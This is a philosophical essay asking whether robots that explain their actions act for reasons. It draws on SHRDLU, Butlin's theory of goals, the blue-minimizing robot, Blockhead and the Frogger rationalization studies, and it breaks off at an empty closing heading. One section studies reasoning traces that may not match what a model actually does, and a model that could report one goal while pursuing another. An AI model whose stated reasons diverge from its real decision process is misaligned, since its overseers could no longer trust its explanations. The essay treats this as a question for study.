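# Do robots that explain their actions have reasons, or only goals?

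## What we ask when we ask a robot why

Some robots can answer when a person asks why they did something. *WHY* (2017), for example, describes software for a robot navigator that answers "Why did you do that?" by filling in sentence templates from the decision rules that produced the move. One of those rules is to get close to the target. Philosophers disagree about what such an answer can show. The robot may have acted for a reason, as a nurse or a porter does, or it may only have pursued a goal that it can name.

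Suppose a hospital robot is carrying a blanket to Mr Osei, a patient in room 4, and a visitor asks it why. It could answer "to reach room 4", "to deliver a blanket", or "because Mr Osei is cold". The first two answers give goals, one of them a step towards the other. The third states a fact about Mr Osei rather than a goal. That fact counts in favour of bringing him a blanket no matter who brings it, so a passing nurse could act on it too.

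### Goals and the three kinds of reason

A goal is a state of affairs that the organisation of a system's behaviour serves to bring about. Even a very simple system can have one. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton (2025) describe a "smart" vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by wandering about, starts up now and then to check the dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. They see little point in denying that it is an agent in some sense. A speck of dust in a draught might follow a similar path across the floor, but only the vacuum cleaner's path is best explained by a task. So everyone can accept that the hospital robot has goals. A goal report is an answer to "why?" that names the goal or sub-goal an action served.

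Reasons are a different matter, and the word covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three.

A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action, though other considerations can outweigh it. Mr Osei is cold, which is a reason to give him the blanket. If he also had a fever that his doctors wanted to bring down, that would be a reason not to, and someone would have to weigh the two.

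A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent acts on because the agent takes it to favour the action, whether or not it really does. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the phrase "in the agent's eyes" for this.

An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened, whether or not anyone acted in the light of it.

The encyclopedia uses Othello to show how normative, motivating and explanatory reasons can differ. He kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so her infidelity can't be a normative reason to kill her, and it would hardly be one even if it were real. Her supposed infidelity still motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Similarly, if Mr Osei's chart were wrong and he were warm, a nurse who trusted it and fetched him a blanket would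 have had no normative reason to do so, at least on the usual view that such reasons are facts. She would still have acted on a consideration, that he was cold, and her mistaken belief would explain what she did. Some philosophers prefer to call a false consideration like hers an "apparent" reason, but they agree that it guided her and that it was about Mr Osei, not her own state of mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a goal or an intention as a motivating factor but not as a motivating reason, because nobody acts in the light of a goal in the way they act in the light of a fact or a supposed fact. The entry describes this usage as partly stipulative and cites philosophers who draw the line elsewhere. In ordinary English, "to warm him up" counts as a reason. But when a nurse gives that answer, the listener fills in that he was cold, that being cold is unpleasant, and that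 she noticed. People disagree about whether there is anything similar to fill in when a robot gives the same answer.

If we ask the robot why it took the lift, it might answer "because the corridor is blocked". That consideration favours taking the lift, given that the robot is going to room 4. On one family of theories in the encyclopedia, any fact that helps explain why an action would achieve something the agent desires is a reason for the agent to do it. On a rival family, the end has to be worth achieving. A robot might therefore handle considerations about means very well but have none that bear on the end, and the harder question about reasons concerns the end.

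### The missed lecture

In the short essay *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2021) asks whether machines have motivating reasons. He concedes that there are plenty of reasons why robots behave as they do. Their programming provides the structuring cause of their behavior, their surroundings provide the triggering cause, and both help explain it. But he distinguishes the reasons *why* we act from the reasons *for which* we act, and holds that the second are at most a part of the first.

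His example is someone who oversleeps and misses a lecture. The oversleeping explains the absence, but it is not a reason for which the person stayed away, because they did not consider it and conclude that it was a reason to miss the lecture. If the person keeps oversleeping and sees a doctor about it, the oversleeping is then a reason for which they act.

Some explanations of the blanket robot's behavior are like explaining a person's lateness by saying they overslept. A sticking wheel explains why the robot arrived late, and a line of code explains why it went to room 4 before room 6. These are good explanations, and an engineer may want no others. But they don't answer Sandis's question of whether a robot ever does something because it takes some consideration to count in favor of doing it.

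Someone can have a great deal of the first kind of explanation and still lack the second. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's layers, tells her how the programmers trained it on millions of old credit cases, and lets her watch it process the numbers for her own case. Lucie is still dissatisfied, reasonably, because she wants to know which considerations the system took into account, such as her income or some late card payments in her early twenties. The bank can show her where her income appears in the input, but after that it can only show her more arithmetic. Even a complete list of causes would not tell Lucie whether the arithmetic contains an answer that nobody has extracted or whether no such answer exists.

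### What "the robot has a reason" can mean

The sentence "the robot has a reason to go to room 4" has at least three readings, and arguments about robots slide between them.

Saying that a robot has a reason to go to room 4 can mean that there is a reason for it to go there. Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, describes a standard picture on which there can be normative reasons only for agents. Watkins thinks this picture is false, because there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when smoke reaches it and for a Venus flytrap to close on its prey. If so, there is certainly a reason for the robot to go to room 4, but this tells us nothing special about robots. Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, reports Bernard Williams's view that someone has a normative reason to do a thing only if they could do it *for* that reason.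 If that holds for machines too, we can't say that there is a reason for the robot to go until we know whether it could act for one. On either view, the fact that there is a reason for the robot to go does not by itself show that the robot went for that reason.

Writing reasons into a robot also doesn't settle whether it has them. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes an AI architecture that represents normative reasons explicitly and ranks them, so that one can override another without deleting it. A blanket robot built this way might store "the patient is cold" and "the patient has a fever" and rank the second above the first. This improves on a bare goal because a person can inspect the ranking and object to it. But it remains open whether the robot takes either fact to favour anything, or only computes with an entry that its designers took to favour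 something.

The sentence can also mean that somebody else had a reason. The hospital bought the robot because patients get cold and nurses are busy. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the end goals of current AI agents, whose own freedom lies mainly in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android as an extreme case of this. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* quotes a passage in which she compares robot and programmer to a character and its author. A novelist may have a good reason for sending a detective to the docks, but it is not the detective's reason. The comparison fits the blanket robot's errand fairly well, but it fits the route less well if the robot worked the route out for itself, since the programmer didn't choose it.

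Finally, the sentence can mean that the robot acted for a reason, which is the sense in dispute. The standard is high even for animals. According to *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, many philosophers believe that nonhuman animals perform actions but cannot act for reasons, because they cannot act on the justifying force of a consideration. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be appropriate to explain an AI system's outputs by its own practical reasons. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff denies that the usual methods for explaining such systems reveal any such reasons. Whether a robot can act for a reason depends largely on what doing so consists in, and theories of that differ.

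### Three questions for the evidence

Someone who hears the robot say "because Mr Osei is cold" could want to know any of the following.

1. Is the account true of the machine? That is, did the thing it cites actually produce the movement? Researchers call an explanation that passes this test faithful.
2. Does the account guide the machine? If the words had been different, would the robot have moved differently?
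3. Does the machine grasp what favours the goal?

People often confuse these questions, but the answer to one can be yes while the answer to the next is no. Suppose a separate program reads the robot's task log an hour later and correctly reports that the robot went to room 4 to deliver a blanket. The report is true, but it had no effect on what the robot did. Now suppose instead that the robot writes "Mr Osei is cold" before it moves, and that this text causes it to go to room 4. The robot might go to the room of whichever patient the text mentions, in which case it would have gone there even if the text had read "Mr Osei is warm". The text would then guide the robot but give a false picture of why it went, because the part about being cold made no difference.

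The question about grasp is the hardest to pin down. A natural test is to change the facts and see whether the robot turns back if, say, Mr Osei has already gone home. *Against Coercion* (2026) distinguishes merely having aims, as many animals do, from being responsive to reasons. Following the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, it requires only a weak form of responsiveness, in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise in at least some alternative situation, and act on it. It suggests that current language models arguably manage some of this already. That may be right, but a robot with the rule "if the bed is empty, return to base" would also turn back, and that rule contains nothing about why anyone wanted a blanket there.

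Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes the same gap in moral reasoning. Someone could recognise moral reasons, give them weights and act accordingly by following a rulebook, without understanding them. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities that understanding involves, which include following someone else's explanation of why something is so, giving the explanation in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. By this standard, a robot on the ward that understood why the blanket helps should be able to work out, if there are no blankets left, that shutting the window would help too.

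Research so far has concentrated on the first two questions. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the answer or the movement. *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency* argues that the large literature on whether such traces are faithful has made little attempt to define reasoning or to distinguish rational inference from other ways of reaching a decision. A finding that a trace is faithful is useful evidence about the trace and the output, but it doesn't show whether the machine understands the reasons in favor of its goal.

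### Answerability and consciousness

This matters in practice because we may want to demand justifications from machines. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, argue that robots whose decisions have ethical consequences must be able to explain the reasons for them. A goal report is a poor justification. If a visitor objects that Mr Osei has a fever and the robot answers "to deliver a blanket", the visitor has nothing to dispute, whereas "because he is cold" is at least a claim the visitor can contest.

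It does not follow that the robot is answerable, meaning that we can sensibly demand a justification from it and hold it to what it offers. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) want systems to give reasons so that *people* can be responsible. Their example is a personnel manager who puts an applicant in his top three and finds that the hiring software has left her out. Unless he can see what the software relied on, he cannot tell whether it is biased against her or is using relevant information he missed, such as a pattern of similar applicants leaving quickly for better jobs. For this purpose, Baum and colleagues can use a loose, "functional" notion of a motivating reason, on which it is information that plays a certain role in determining the output, with no awareness required. That seems enough to help the manager,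 but it is much less clear that it would make the software answerable.

Awareness raises the question of consciousness, which is a different property from acting for reasons, though some authors link the two. Semler cites Carissa Véliz, who holds that algorithms are not responsive to reasons because they are not sentient. Semler argues that sentience is not required. On her account, an agent with no inner experience acts for a reason if it picks up the phone because it believes a friend is calling and wants to chat. She defends the possibility of such an agent, without claiming that existing systems possess concepts. If she is right, the blanket robot could have reasons even if it feels nothing, and showing that it acts for reasons would not show that it has any inner experience.

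## How a robot produces its answer, and what a goal report contains

What a robot's answer can show depends on how the robot produced it, and this is unusually easy to trace in an early program called SHRDLU. Terry Winograd wrote it at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It controlled a simulated robot with one eye and one hand, in a world containing only a table, a box, and some colored blocks and pyramids, shown on a display screen. A person typed commands and questions in ordinary English, and the program moved the blocks and typed replies.

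In Winograd's published dialogue, the user tells the program SHRDLU to stack up both of the red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. SHRDLU sets a large red block on the table and a large green cube on top of it. It needs a small red cube to finish the stack, but a green pyramid is standing on that cube, so it moves the pyramid first. Later the user asks when it picked up the pyramid, then why, and then why again about each answer. A series of questions like this is a chain of whys, and SHRDLU's has five answers.

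### The goals behind SHRDLU's answers

SHRDLU has a procedure for each kind of job, and most procedures work by setting further goals. To put one block on another, the program has to grasp the block. To grasp it, the program has to clear the block's top, usually by putting whatever is there on the table, which means grasping that object too. The procedures keep calling one another until they reach simple hand movements.

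The program records the larger jobs as it does them. Each record holds a starting time, an ending time and a "reason", which is the name of the nearest recorded goal above the job. If the job came straight from a typed command, it has no goal above it, so the program enters a special symbol instead.

When the user asks why, the program finds the record of the event, looks up the goal given as its reason, and expresses that goal in English with a short template. For example, the template for putting one object on another combines the verb, the name of the first object, "on" and the name of the second. The table shows the chain upwards from the pyramid.

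| What the program did | What its record gives as the reason | Its answer to "why?" |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up the green pyramid | Get rid of the pyramid | "To get rid of it" |
| Got rid of the pyramid | Clear the top of the red cube | "To clean off the red cube" |
| Cleared the top of the red cube | Put the red cube on the green cube | "To put it on a large green cube" |
| Put the red cube on the green cube | Stack up the three objects | "To stack up" the three objects, which it lists |
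| Stacked up the three objects | The symbol for a typed command | "Because you asked me to" |

Only the last answer begins with "because". By then the program has run out of higher goals and reached the special symbol, for which it has a fixed phrase.

The link at the bottom of the chain is less direct than it appears in the table. The program keeps no record of a pick-up that happens in the middle of another job. When the user asks about the pyramid, the program searches its records, finds that it got rid of the pyramid, and infers that it picked it up. It then creates a record of the pick-up and enters getting rid of the pyramid as the reason. So the program reconstructed the answer "to get rid of it", but the answer is correct because the hand did grasp the pyramid for that purpose.

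The dialogue was also a demonstration of what the mechanism could do when it worked. Winograd said in a 1991 interview that he had worked through the dialogue line by line, and that a question not in it had only some chance of getting an answer.

### What the answers establish and what they leave out

SHRDLU's answers are true and faithful. The program moved the pyramid because the procedure for clearing the cube required it, and the answer names that procedure's goal. The answer did not guide the program's actions, since the program typed it after the stacking was over.

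The answers also help people predict what the program will do. Someone who learns that it moved the pyramid to clean off the cube can expect it to leave the pyramid alone if the cube is already clear. That prediction is correct because the clearing procedure first checks whether the top of the cube is free and does nothing if it is.

SHRDLU does not make up an explanation when it has nothing to report. At one point the user asks why it dropped a certain block. It has no record of dropping any block, so it replies that it can't explain a non-existent event. A system that produced whatever explanation sounded plausible might well have explained the drop anyway.

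Winograd said of the chain that the program has "some understanding of its own motives". That is fair if a motive is just the next goal up in the chain. But the records leave out a good deal that a person would mention. When SHRDLU chose a green cube for the stack, it took one with nothing on it, so it did not have to clear the top. The bare top counted in favor of that cube, and Winograd wrote the procedures to look for such advantages. But a record holds only two times and a goal, so SHRDLU could not answer a "why?" question with "because nothing was standing on it".

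None of the program's answers includes a reason for having a stack. The closest thing in its data is a remark the user made shortly before ordering the stack, about liking blocks that are not red and disliking anything that supports a pyramid. The program used this remark to answer questions about what the user liked, but it still stacked the red blocks when ordered to. It turned down only orders it could not carry out, as when it tried to stack two pyramids and failed.

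In SHRDLU, "Because you asked me to" means only that the user typed in the goal, although a request can be a good reason for a person to do something. To find out what the stack was good for, someone would have had to ask the user.

### Logs, narrators and reasoning traces

SHRDLU could answer as it did because its goals were explicit and it kept a record of them. Engineers have found other ways to make robots explain their actions. These methods differ in what information the component that produces the explanation has about the component that controls the robot's actions.

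The method closest to SHRDLU's is to fill in sentences from a log, or from the rule that produced a decision, as the navigator software in *WHY* does. The speaking part then has only what the engineers chose to record. Suppose the blanket robot's log contains its destination, its cargo and a note that the corridor was blocked. The robot can explain why it took the lift, but it can't say that Mr Osei is cold. If a nurse had typed "patient cold" into the order form, the robot could read that out too. It would then be giving a real normative reason, and probably the nurse's own reason for placing the order, even if it hadn't used the entry in deciding what to do.

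Another method is to train a separate network on human commentary, such as what people say while they play a video game. The network learns to produce the sentence a person would probably say after a given move in a given situation. It receives information about the robot's situation and action but not about how the robot chose that action, so its explanation might be right, but only by luck. Two robots that worked in completely different ways would get the same explanation if they made the same move in the same situation. Nurses say "because he is cold" when they bring blankets, so the network could give that explanation for a robot that had no means of detecting cold.

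Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Some of these models write a reasoning trace first. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes such traces as attempts to make causal relationships, counterfactuals and task constraints explicit before the robot commits to an action. It adds that the reasoning must be consistent with geometry, physics and what the robot then does.

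The trace comes before the movement, whereas in SHRDLU the explanation came after, so the trace can't draw on any record of the movement. It is more like a statement of intent than a report, and it is accurate only if the acting part of the system follows it.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the design as a product of two probabilities. Let $o$ be what the robot observes, $z$ the trace and $a$ the action. Then

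$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The model produces a trace given the observation, then an action given both the trace and the observation. The second $o$ on the right means that the movement can depend directly on the camera image. If the last factor were $\pi(a \mid z)$, the image could affect the movement only through the text.

The strongest kind of faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues define rules out this direct route. In their driving planner, a trace contains a description of the scene, then a justification for a move, and then a maneuver such as keeping to the lane or turning right. For the trace to be fully faithful, each step must depend only on the step before it, and the action only on the last step. If someone overwrote "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever the image showed. They also point out that a model's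 words and actions may agree at every step even though it computes the action by a pathway that bypasses the words. Agreement is therefore necessary for this kind of faithfulness but doesn't prove it.

Their planner and the Alpamayo driving models, which they also studied, are examples of the design from 2026, although the robot in each case is a car. Developers usually train such models first on annotated demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behavior to earn a higher score. When the score depends only on how accurate the car's path is, training corrects the trace only insofar as the trace affects the path.

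*$R^3$* (2026) describes a robot model that writes a free-form reasoning trace followed by a high-level instruction. The model was tested on the same 30 scenes at different stages of training. The base model followed this format in only 19 of them, and sometimes gave the instruction before the reasoning. Because the model writes one word after another, reasoning that came after the instruction could not have influenced it. After further training, all 30 outputs had the right format.

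Training also changed the length and style of the traces. They averaged 1,079 characters in the base model, 563 after an intermediate round of training and 696 after reinforcement learning. By then, they included more explicit restatements of the task's constraints before the model acted. Training therefore partly determines how thoughtful a robot's reasoning sounds, and a robot whose trace mentions more considerations does not necessarily use more of them.

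### When a goal belongs to the machine

All these designs can produce an answer that names a goal, but the goal may not be the robot's own. We can describe a thermostat as trying to keep a room warm, but this may be only our way of talking, or the goal may belong to whoever set the dial. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) offers a test based on how the machine came to behave as it does.

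Butlin separates having a goal from having a function. A heart's function is to pump blood, which it can do well or badly, but it doesn't pursue anything. Butlin thinks that AlexNet, a neural network that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, also has a function but no goal. In training, AlexNet received the correct label after each picture and was adjusted to fit. Its answers had no effect on which picture came next, so it never had to learn that one answer might lead to a better position than another.

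To have a goal, on Butlin's account, a system must produce its outputs as the result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to what he calls instrumental value. The process has to take in information about how outputs change the situation that the system faces next, and it has to favor outputs that bring more reward over a whole episode. Reinforcement learning can do this. One of his examples is a system that learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate, $Q(s, a)$, of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it shifts the estimate in the direction of an error term:

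$$R + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate in $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose the blanket robot learns this way. It gets a reward of 10 for handing over a blanket and nothing for anything else, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and all its estimates start at zero. The first time it hands over a blanket in room 4, which ends the episode, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. If it corrects the estimate in full, its estimate for handing over a blanket becomes 10. The next time it takes the lift to room 4, it gets no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Taking the lift gains value only because it leads to a delivery. From then on, we can explain why the robot takes the lift by saying that lift rides have led to deliveries. For Butlin, that kind of explanation justifies attributing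 a goal to the system as a whole. He doesn't claim that such a system has the goal in mind as a person would.

SHRDLU fails this test. Its steps serve further steps, but Butlin holds that a planner working from a model supplied by its programmer is not an agent, because it hasn't learned. SHRDLU's answers are still true reports of goals in the broader sense, since its behavior is organized to build the stack, but on Butlin's account those goals are not its own.

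Robots that learn only by imitation don't meet Butlin's condition for agency either. He imagines a system that learns from labeled examples to copy every move of a reinforcement learner. The copy would behave just like the original, yet he denies that it would be an agent, because it did not itself learn from the consequences of its actions. The same would apply to a robot that had learned only to reproduce nurses' recorded movements.

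Calling a robot's training reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that the robot has a goal by Butlin's test. In the training that Foutter and colleagues describe, the model scores higher the closer its proposed path is to the one an expert drove in a recording. The proposed path doesn't change what happens next in the recording, so in that respect the task resembles AlexNet's. The model's words do affect what it writes next, and it might learn to choose them for that effect. But if this gives the model a goal, the goal would seem to be matching the expert's path, so a robot could have one goal and report a different one, such as yielding to another car.

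An obvious objection to the test is that it gives too much weight to the past. If the reinforcement learner and its copy behave identically, then "it is trying to get the blanket to room 4" predicts the behavior of both equally well, and it is hard to see why only one of them should have the goal. Daniel Dennett raised a similar question about Fred Dretske's theory, which Butlin builds on. He asked why learning must set up the link between a system's inner states and its behavior, when evolution or design could do it. Butlin mentions the reply that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but he admits that this reply is unsatisfying and accepts Dretske's requirement without fully defending it. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance, would not be an agent at first. This is hard to accept, since the replica could fetch a blanket for a cold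 patient and explain why as well as a nurse could.

Butlin can reply that a history of learning gives a machine's behavior a standard to meet. The machine produces its present outputs because similar earlier ones were rewarded, so they have a purpose that they can fail to serve. This plausibly explains where such a standard comes from in a trained machine, but it doesn't show that learning is the only possible source.

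A goal report can be true whichever side is right, because its truth depends on how the machine is organized now. Even if a goal belongs to the machine by Butlin's test, there may be no good reason to pursue it. The learning rule raises the value assigned to whatever leads to reward, and it would work the same way if the robot earned its 10 points by taking blankets away from cold patients.

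## The argument that narration adds only mimicry

Suppose engineers give the blanket robot a voice, so that it says "because Mr Osei is cold" as it sets off. Skeptics hold that the voice changes nothing important, because a machine can learn to talk about reasons the way people do without understanding any. No single published work seems to state the whole argument, so the numbered version here is a reconstruction.

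1. Pursuing a goal in silence does not amount to having a reason for pursuing it.
2. Narration, meaning a robot's verbal account of what it is doing and why, adds only a further output: sentences that match the goal or the behavior.
3. A system can produce such sentences by copying how people explain themselves, without grasping what favors the goal.
4. Having a reason requires that grasp.

Therefore, narration does not supply reasons.

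Here, "having a reason" means acting for one. Premise 1 is close to Sandis's point that what explains someone's behavior need not be anything they considered. Researchers can test premise 2 by changing a robot's words and seeing whether it moves differently, and the premise turns out to be true of some designs and doubtful for others. Premise 4 is a philosophical claim that some theories of action reject. Premise 3 gives the argument its name, and both thought experiments and working software are relevant to it.

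### The blue-minimizing robot

In his 2011 essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. It rolls forward and scans the scene with its camera. If the blue value of what it sees passes a threshold, it fires the laser at the blue area and then moves on. Someone watching would conclude that its goal is to get rid of blue things. Perhaps a hospital uses it to destroy cancer cells marked with a blue dye.

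Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module has no access to the robot's code and can only watch what the robot does, so it might well reach the same conclusion as the onlookers. If it could talk, it would presumably tell a visitor that it was destroying blue objects.

Now a gray projector casts a blue hologram in front of the robot. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot ignores it and shoots at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. Teaching the module how holograms work makes no difference, because only the color threshold controls the laser. If someone puts a lens over the camera that makes yellow things look blue, the robot shoots yellow things. The module notices the mistake and may be horrified by it, but it can't stop the laser.

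Premise 2 is true of this robot because Alexander designed it that way. Any commentary from the module would be an extra output with no connection to the laser. The robot may not even have the goal that the commentary names. Alexander concludes that it simply executes a behavior, and that the goal of reducing blue belonged to whoever built it. SHRDLU's answers were better because they named goals that its procedures had actually set. The module can only guess at a goal from the outside, and the hologram shows that the guess is wrong.

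The case fits premise 3 less well, because the module is not a mimic. It could understand why destroying cancer cells is worth doing and explain it in its own words. But the laser wouldn't fire for that reason, because the module's understanding has no effect on it. So even if premise 4 is right that acting for a reason requires grasping what favors the goal, that grasp must also have some control over what the robot does.

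Readers who commented on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagined versions of the robot that talk. In one, when someone asks who should decide what it wants, the robot gives a long, modest speech about deferring to a smarter and kinder version of itself, then goes back to shooting at blue things. In another, the robot says it wants to make babies happy and help a grandmother out of a burning building, but it breaks down if anyone asks it to clarify. The first robot's speech may be excellent, but it doesn't affect what the robot does. One more question is enough to show that the second robot has only two prepared answers, which is the situation premise 3 describes.

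### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could reply sensibly to anything a person typed by looking up its replies in a table. If a conversation can last only so long, there is a finite number of ways to open it and a finite number of sensible replies to each. Block imagined programmers storing a sensible reply to every possible opening, then to every possible next remark, and so on to the end. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation alone. Block thought it plainly was not intelligent, and other philosophers have nicknamed it Blockhead.

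Suppose the blanket robot had such a table. A visitor could ask why it brought a blanket, whether shutting the window would have helped, and what it would do if Mr Osei had a fever, and get a good answer each time. Those answers would show that the people who wrote the table understood why cold patients need blankets, but the machine would only be matching strings of letters. So premise 3, as a claim about what is possible, is very hard to deny, no matter how probing the visitor's questions are.

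But nobody could build the table. Even if the visitor had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn, the programmers would have to store 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ for the tenth. A real robot that answered ten such questions well would have to do something other than look up its replies. That might still fall short of understanding, but Blockhead gives us no reason to think so. Block concluded only that some internal structures don't produce intelligence, no matter how good the conversation is. He did not claim that only one kind of structure can.

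### A narrator for Frogger

Software close to what premise 3 describes has existed since 2017. In the arcade game Frogger, the player steers a frog across a busy road and then across a river on floating logs. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues used the game to develop a program that explains moves the way a person would (*Rationalization*, 2017).

The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, and obtained 225 pairs of a move and a remark. They used these to write a grammar, a set of rules for choosing a suitable sentence in a given situation, and generated training examples from it. A neural network then learned to turn three inputs into a sentence: the board before the move, the move itself and the board afterwards. So when the network explained why the frog had made a move, it already had the result, which was not available when the move was chosen.

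Ehsan and colleagues tested the network on situations it had not seen in training. Depending on how crowded the board was, its sentence matched the right rule of the grammar in 69 to 80 percent of cases. Always using the most common rule would have been right in 17 to 20 percent. These figures measure how well the network reproduced human commentary. The researchers say that the commentary need not be true of the system that chose the moves, and the test didn't check whether it was.

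The researchers then asked 53 people to imagine sheltering in a dome while robots fetched food for them through a dangerous landscape. The participants watched videos of three robots that moved in the same way. One explained its moves as a person might, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. Participants most often ranked the explaining robot first for satisfaction. One felt able to get into its mind, and another said it felt like a friend. Since the robots moved identically, only the words could have made the difference.

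*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), a larger project, dropped the grammar and trained a network directly on what people said. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds while the player explained the move aloud. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text. Sixty players produced over 2,000 examples this way. One version of the network received the whole board, and the other received only a 7-by-7 patch around the frog.

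Many of the resulting sentences are good explanations. The narrow version's explanation for one move to the right was that there were cars to the left and in front, so it had to move right to avoid them. If the frog is to survive, those cars do count in favor of moving right. But another sentence, from the whole-board version, was that it needed to make sure the "laws" were aligned before jumping. The transcription software had presumably misheard "logs", and the network learned the mistake. None of the examples the researchers printed gives a reason for wanting the frog to get across.

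A group of 128 people rated the explanations on whether they inspired confidence, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's sentences scored higher than human remarks picked at random and lower than the best human ones. Another 65 people compared the two versions of the network, and most preferred the one with the whole board. They favored it by 48 to 15 when asked which version gave them more confidence in the agent.

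People liked the whole-board explanations because they seemed to show foresight and an awareness of the entire scene. But Ehsan and colleagues had also found that a learning program can play Frogger well with information about only a limited area around the frog. If the preferred explanations had accompanied that program's moves, people would have thought it had considered parts of the board it had no information about. The moves in these studies came from human players, so participants were judging how well a network explained what another person had done, and their approval is not evidence about a machine's reasons for moving.

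The network is tiny and old by current standards, but it is still a useful example for premise 3 because it learned to give explanations by copying players. It is less useful for understanding vision-language-action models, in which the same network may write the words and choose the movement.

### Two conclusions

"Narration does not supply reasons" could mean that a robot's narration doesn't prove that it has reasons, or that a narrating robot has none. Premises 3 and 4 support only the first, weaker claim.

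Some notation makes this easier to see. Let $N(x)$ mean that $x$ narrates, $G(x)$ that $x$ grasps what favors its goal, and $R(x)$ that $x$ has a reason for pursuing it. The diamond means "it is possible that" and the box means "necessarily". Premises 3 and 4 then become:

$$\Diamond\,\exists x\,(N(x) \wedge \neg G(x))$$

$$\Box\,\forall x\,(R(x) \rightarrow G(x))$$

Together they imply

$$\Diamond\,\exists x\,(N(x) \wedge \neg R(x))$$

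Something could narrate without having a reason, so narration doesn't prove that the narrator has reasons. To show that narrating robots have no reasons, the skeptic would need a much stronger version of premise 3, that every narrating robot lacks the grasp. Neither Blockhead nor the Frogger network comes close to showing that.

People can also copy explanations. An actor playing a nurse can say "because he is cold" while putting a blanket over a colleague who is sweating under the stage lights. The actor has copied the line from nurses. If the mere possibility of copying showed that a speaker had no reasons, real nurses would have none either.

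Premises 1 and 2 suggest another route to the stronger conclusion. If a silent robot has no reasons, and adding words changes nothing else about it, then the talking robot has no reasons either. This inference is valid, but it needs more than premise 1, which is only that pursuing a goal isn't *enough* for having a reason. A silent robot could still have reasons because of something else about it, just as a nurse who never explains herself has reasons. So the skeptic has to establish, for a particular robot, that the silent version had no reasons and that the words change nothing else. With a program as easy to inspect as SHRDLU, someone can look for the missing grasp in the code. This is much harder with a large network that learned to write and move together.

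The weaker conclusion still matters because it affects how much we should learn from hearing a robot explain itself. Suppose that 10 of 100 robots grasp what favors their goals and 90 don't. Their makers trained them all on human explanations, so they all narrate equally well. Someone who hears one of them narrate should still think there is a 10 percent chance that it has this grasp. Because of the mimicry, its narration isn't evidence for or against a grasp.

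Suppose that 9 of the 10 robots with the grasp pass a harder test, but only 9 of the 90 others do. Half of the 18 robots that pass have the grasp, so passing raises the chance that a robot has it from 10 to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that useful evidence would have to be something that mimics usually get wrong.

### Whether copying can lead to understanding

Someone who thinks that narrating robots might have reasons can accept all this and still object to the phrase "only mimicry". Children learn to give reasons partly by copying adults, and many say "because it's not fair" before they know what fairness is. They come to understand such reasons later, and nobody doubts their understanding because it began with copying.

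There may also be a limit to how well a system can copy without understanding. A robot on the ward might have to explain why it fetched a blanket for Mr Osei, shut the window for someone else, and took a blanket away from a patient with a fever. Blockhead could do this by storing every answer, but no real machine has enough memory for that. A smaller system has to find some pattern in the answers, and the obvious pattern is that being too cold or too hot is bad for patients. A system that used this pattern to produce its explanations would have at least part of what premise 4 requires.

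The skeptic can reasonably reply that the system only needs to learn the pattern in what people say. If the hospital's staff had always defended a cruel policy of rationing blankets, a network trained on their talk would learn to defend it just as fluently. Predicting which reasons people will give is a different skill from recognizing which reasons are good, even if the two often produce the same sentence. The blue-minimizing robot also shows that even if the part that talks understands, this doesn't help when another part controls the laser.

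The skeptic can also appeal to simplicity. If training on human talk explains why the robot says "because he is cold", we can account for the sentence without supposing that the robot has reasons. That seems right, so we shouldn't credit a robot with reasons just because it narrates its actions. But this doesn't show that the robot has no reasons, since knowing where it got its words doesn't tell us what else it learned in training. With a nurse, we also have evidence from her behavior. She fetches blankets when nobody is there to ask her about it, and she reconsiders when she sees that a patient is sweating.

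### What listeners can tell

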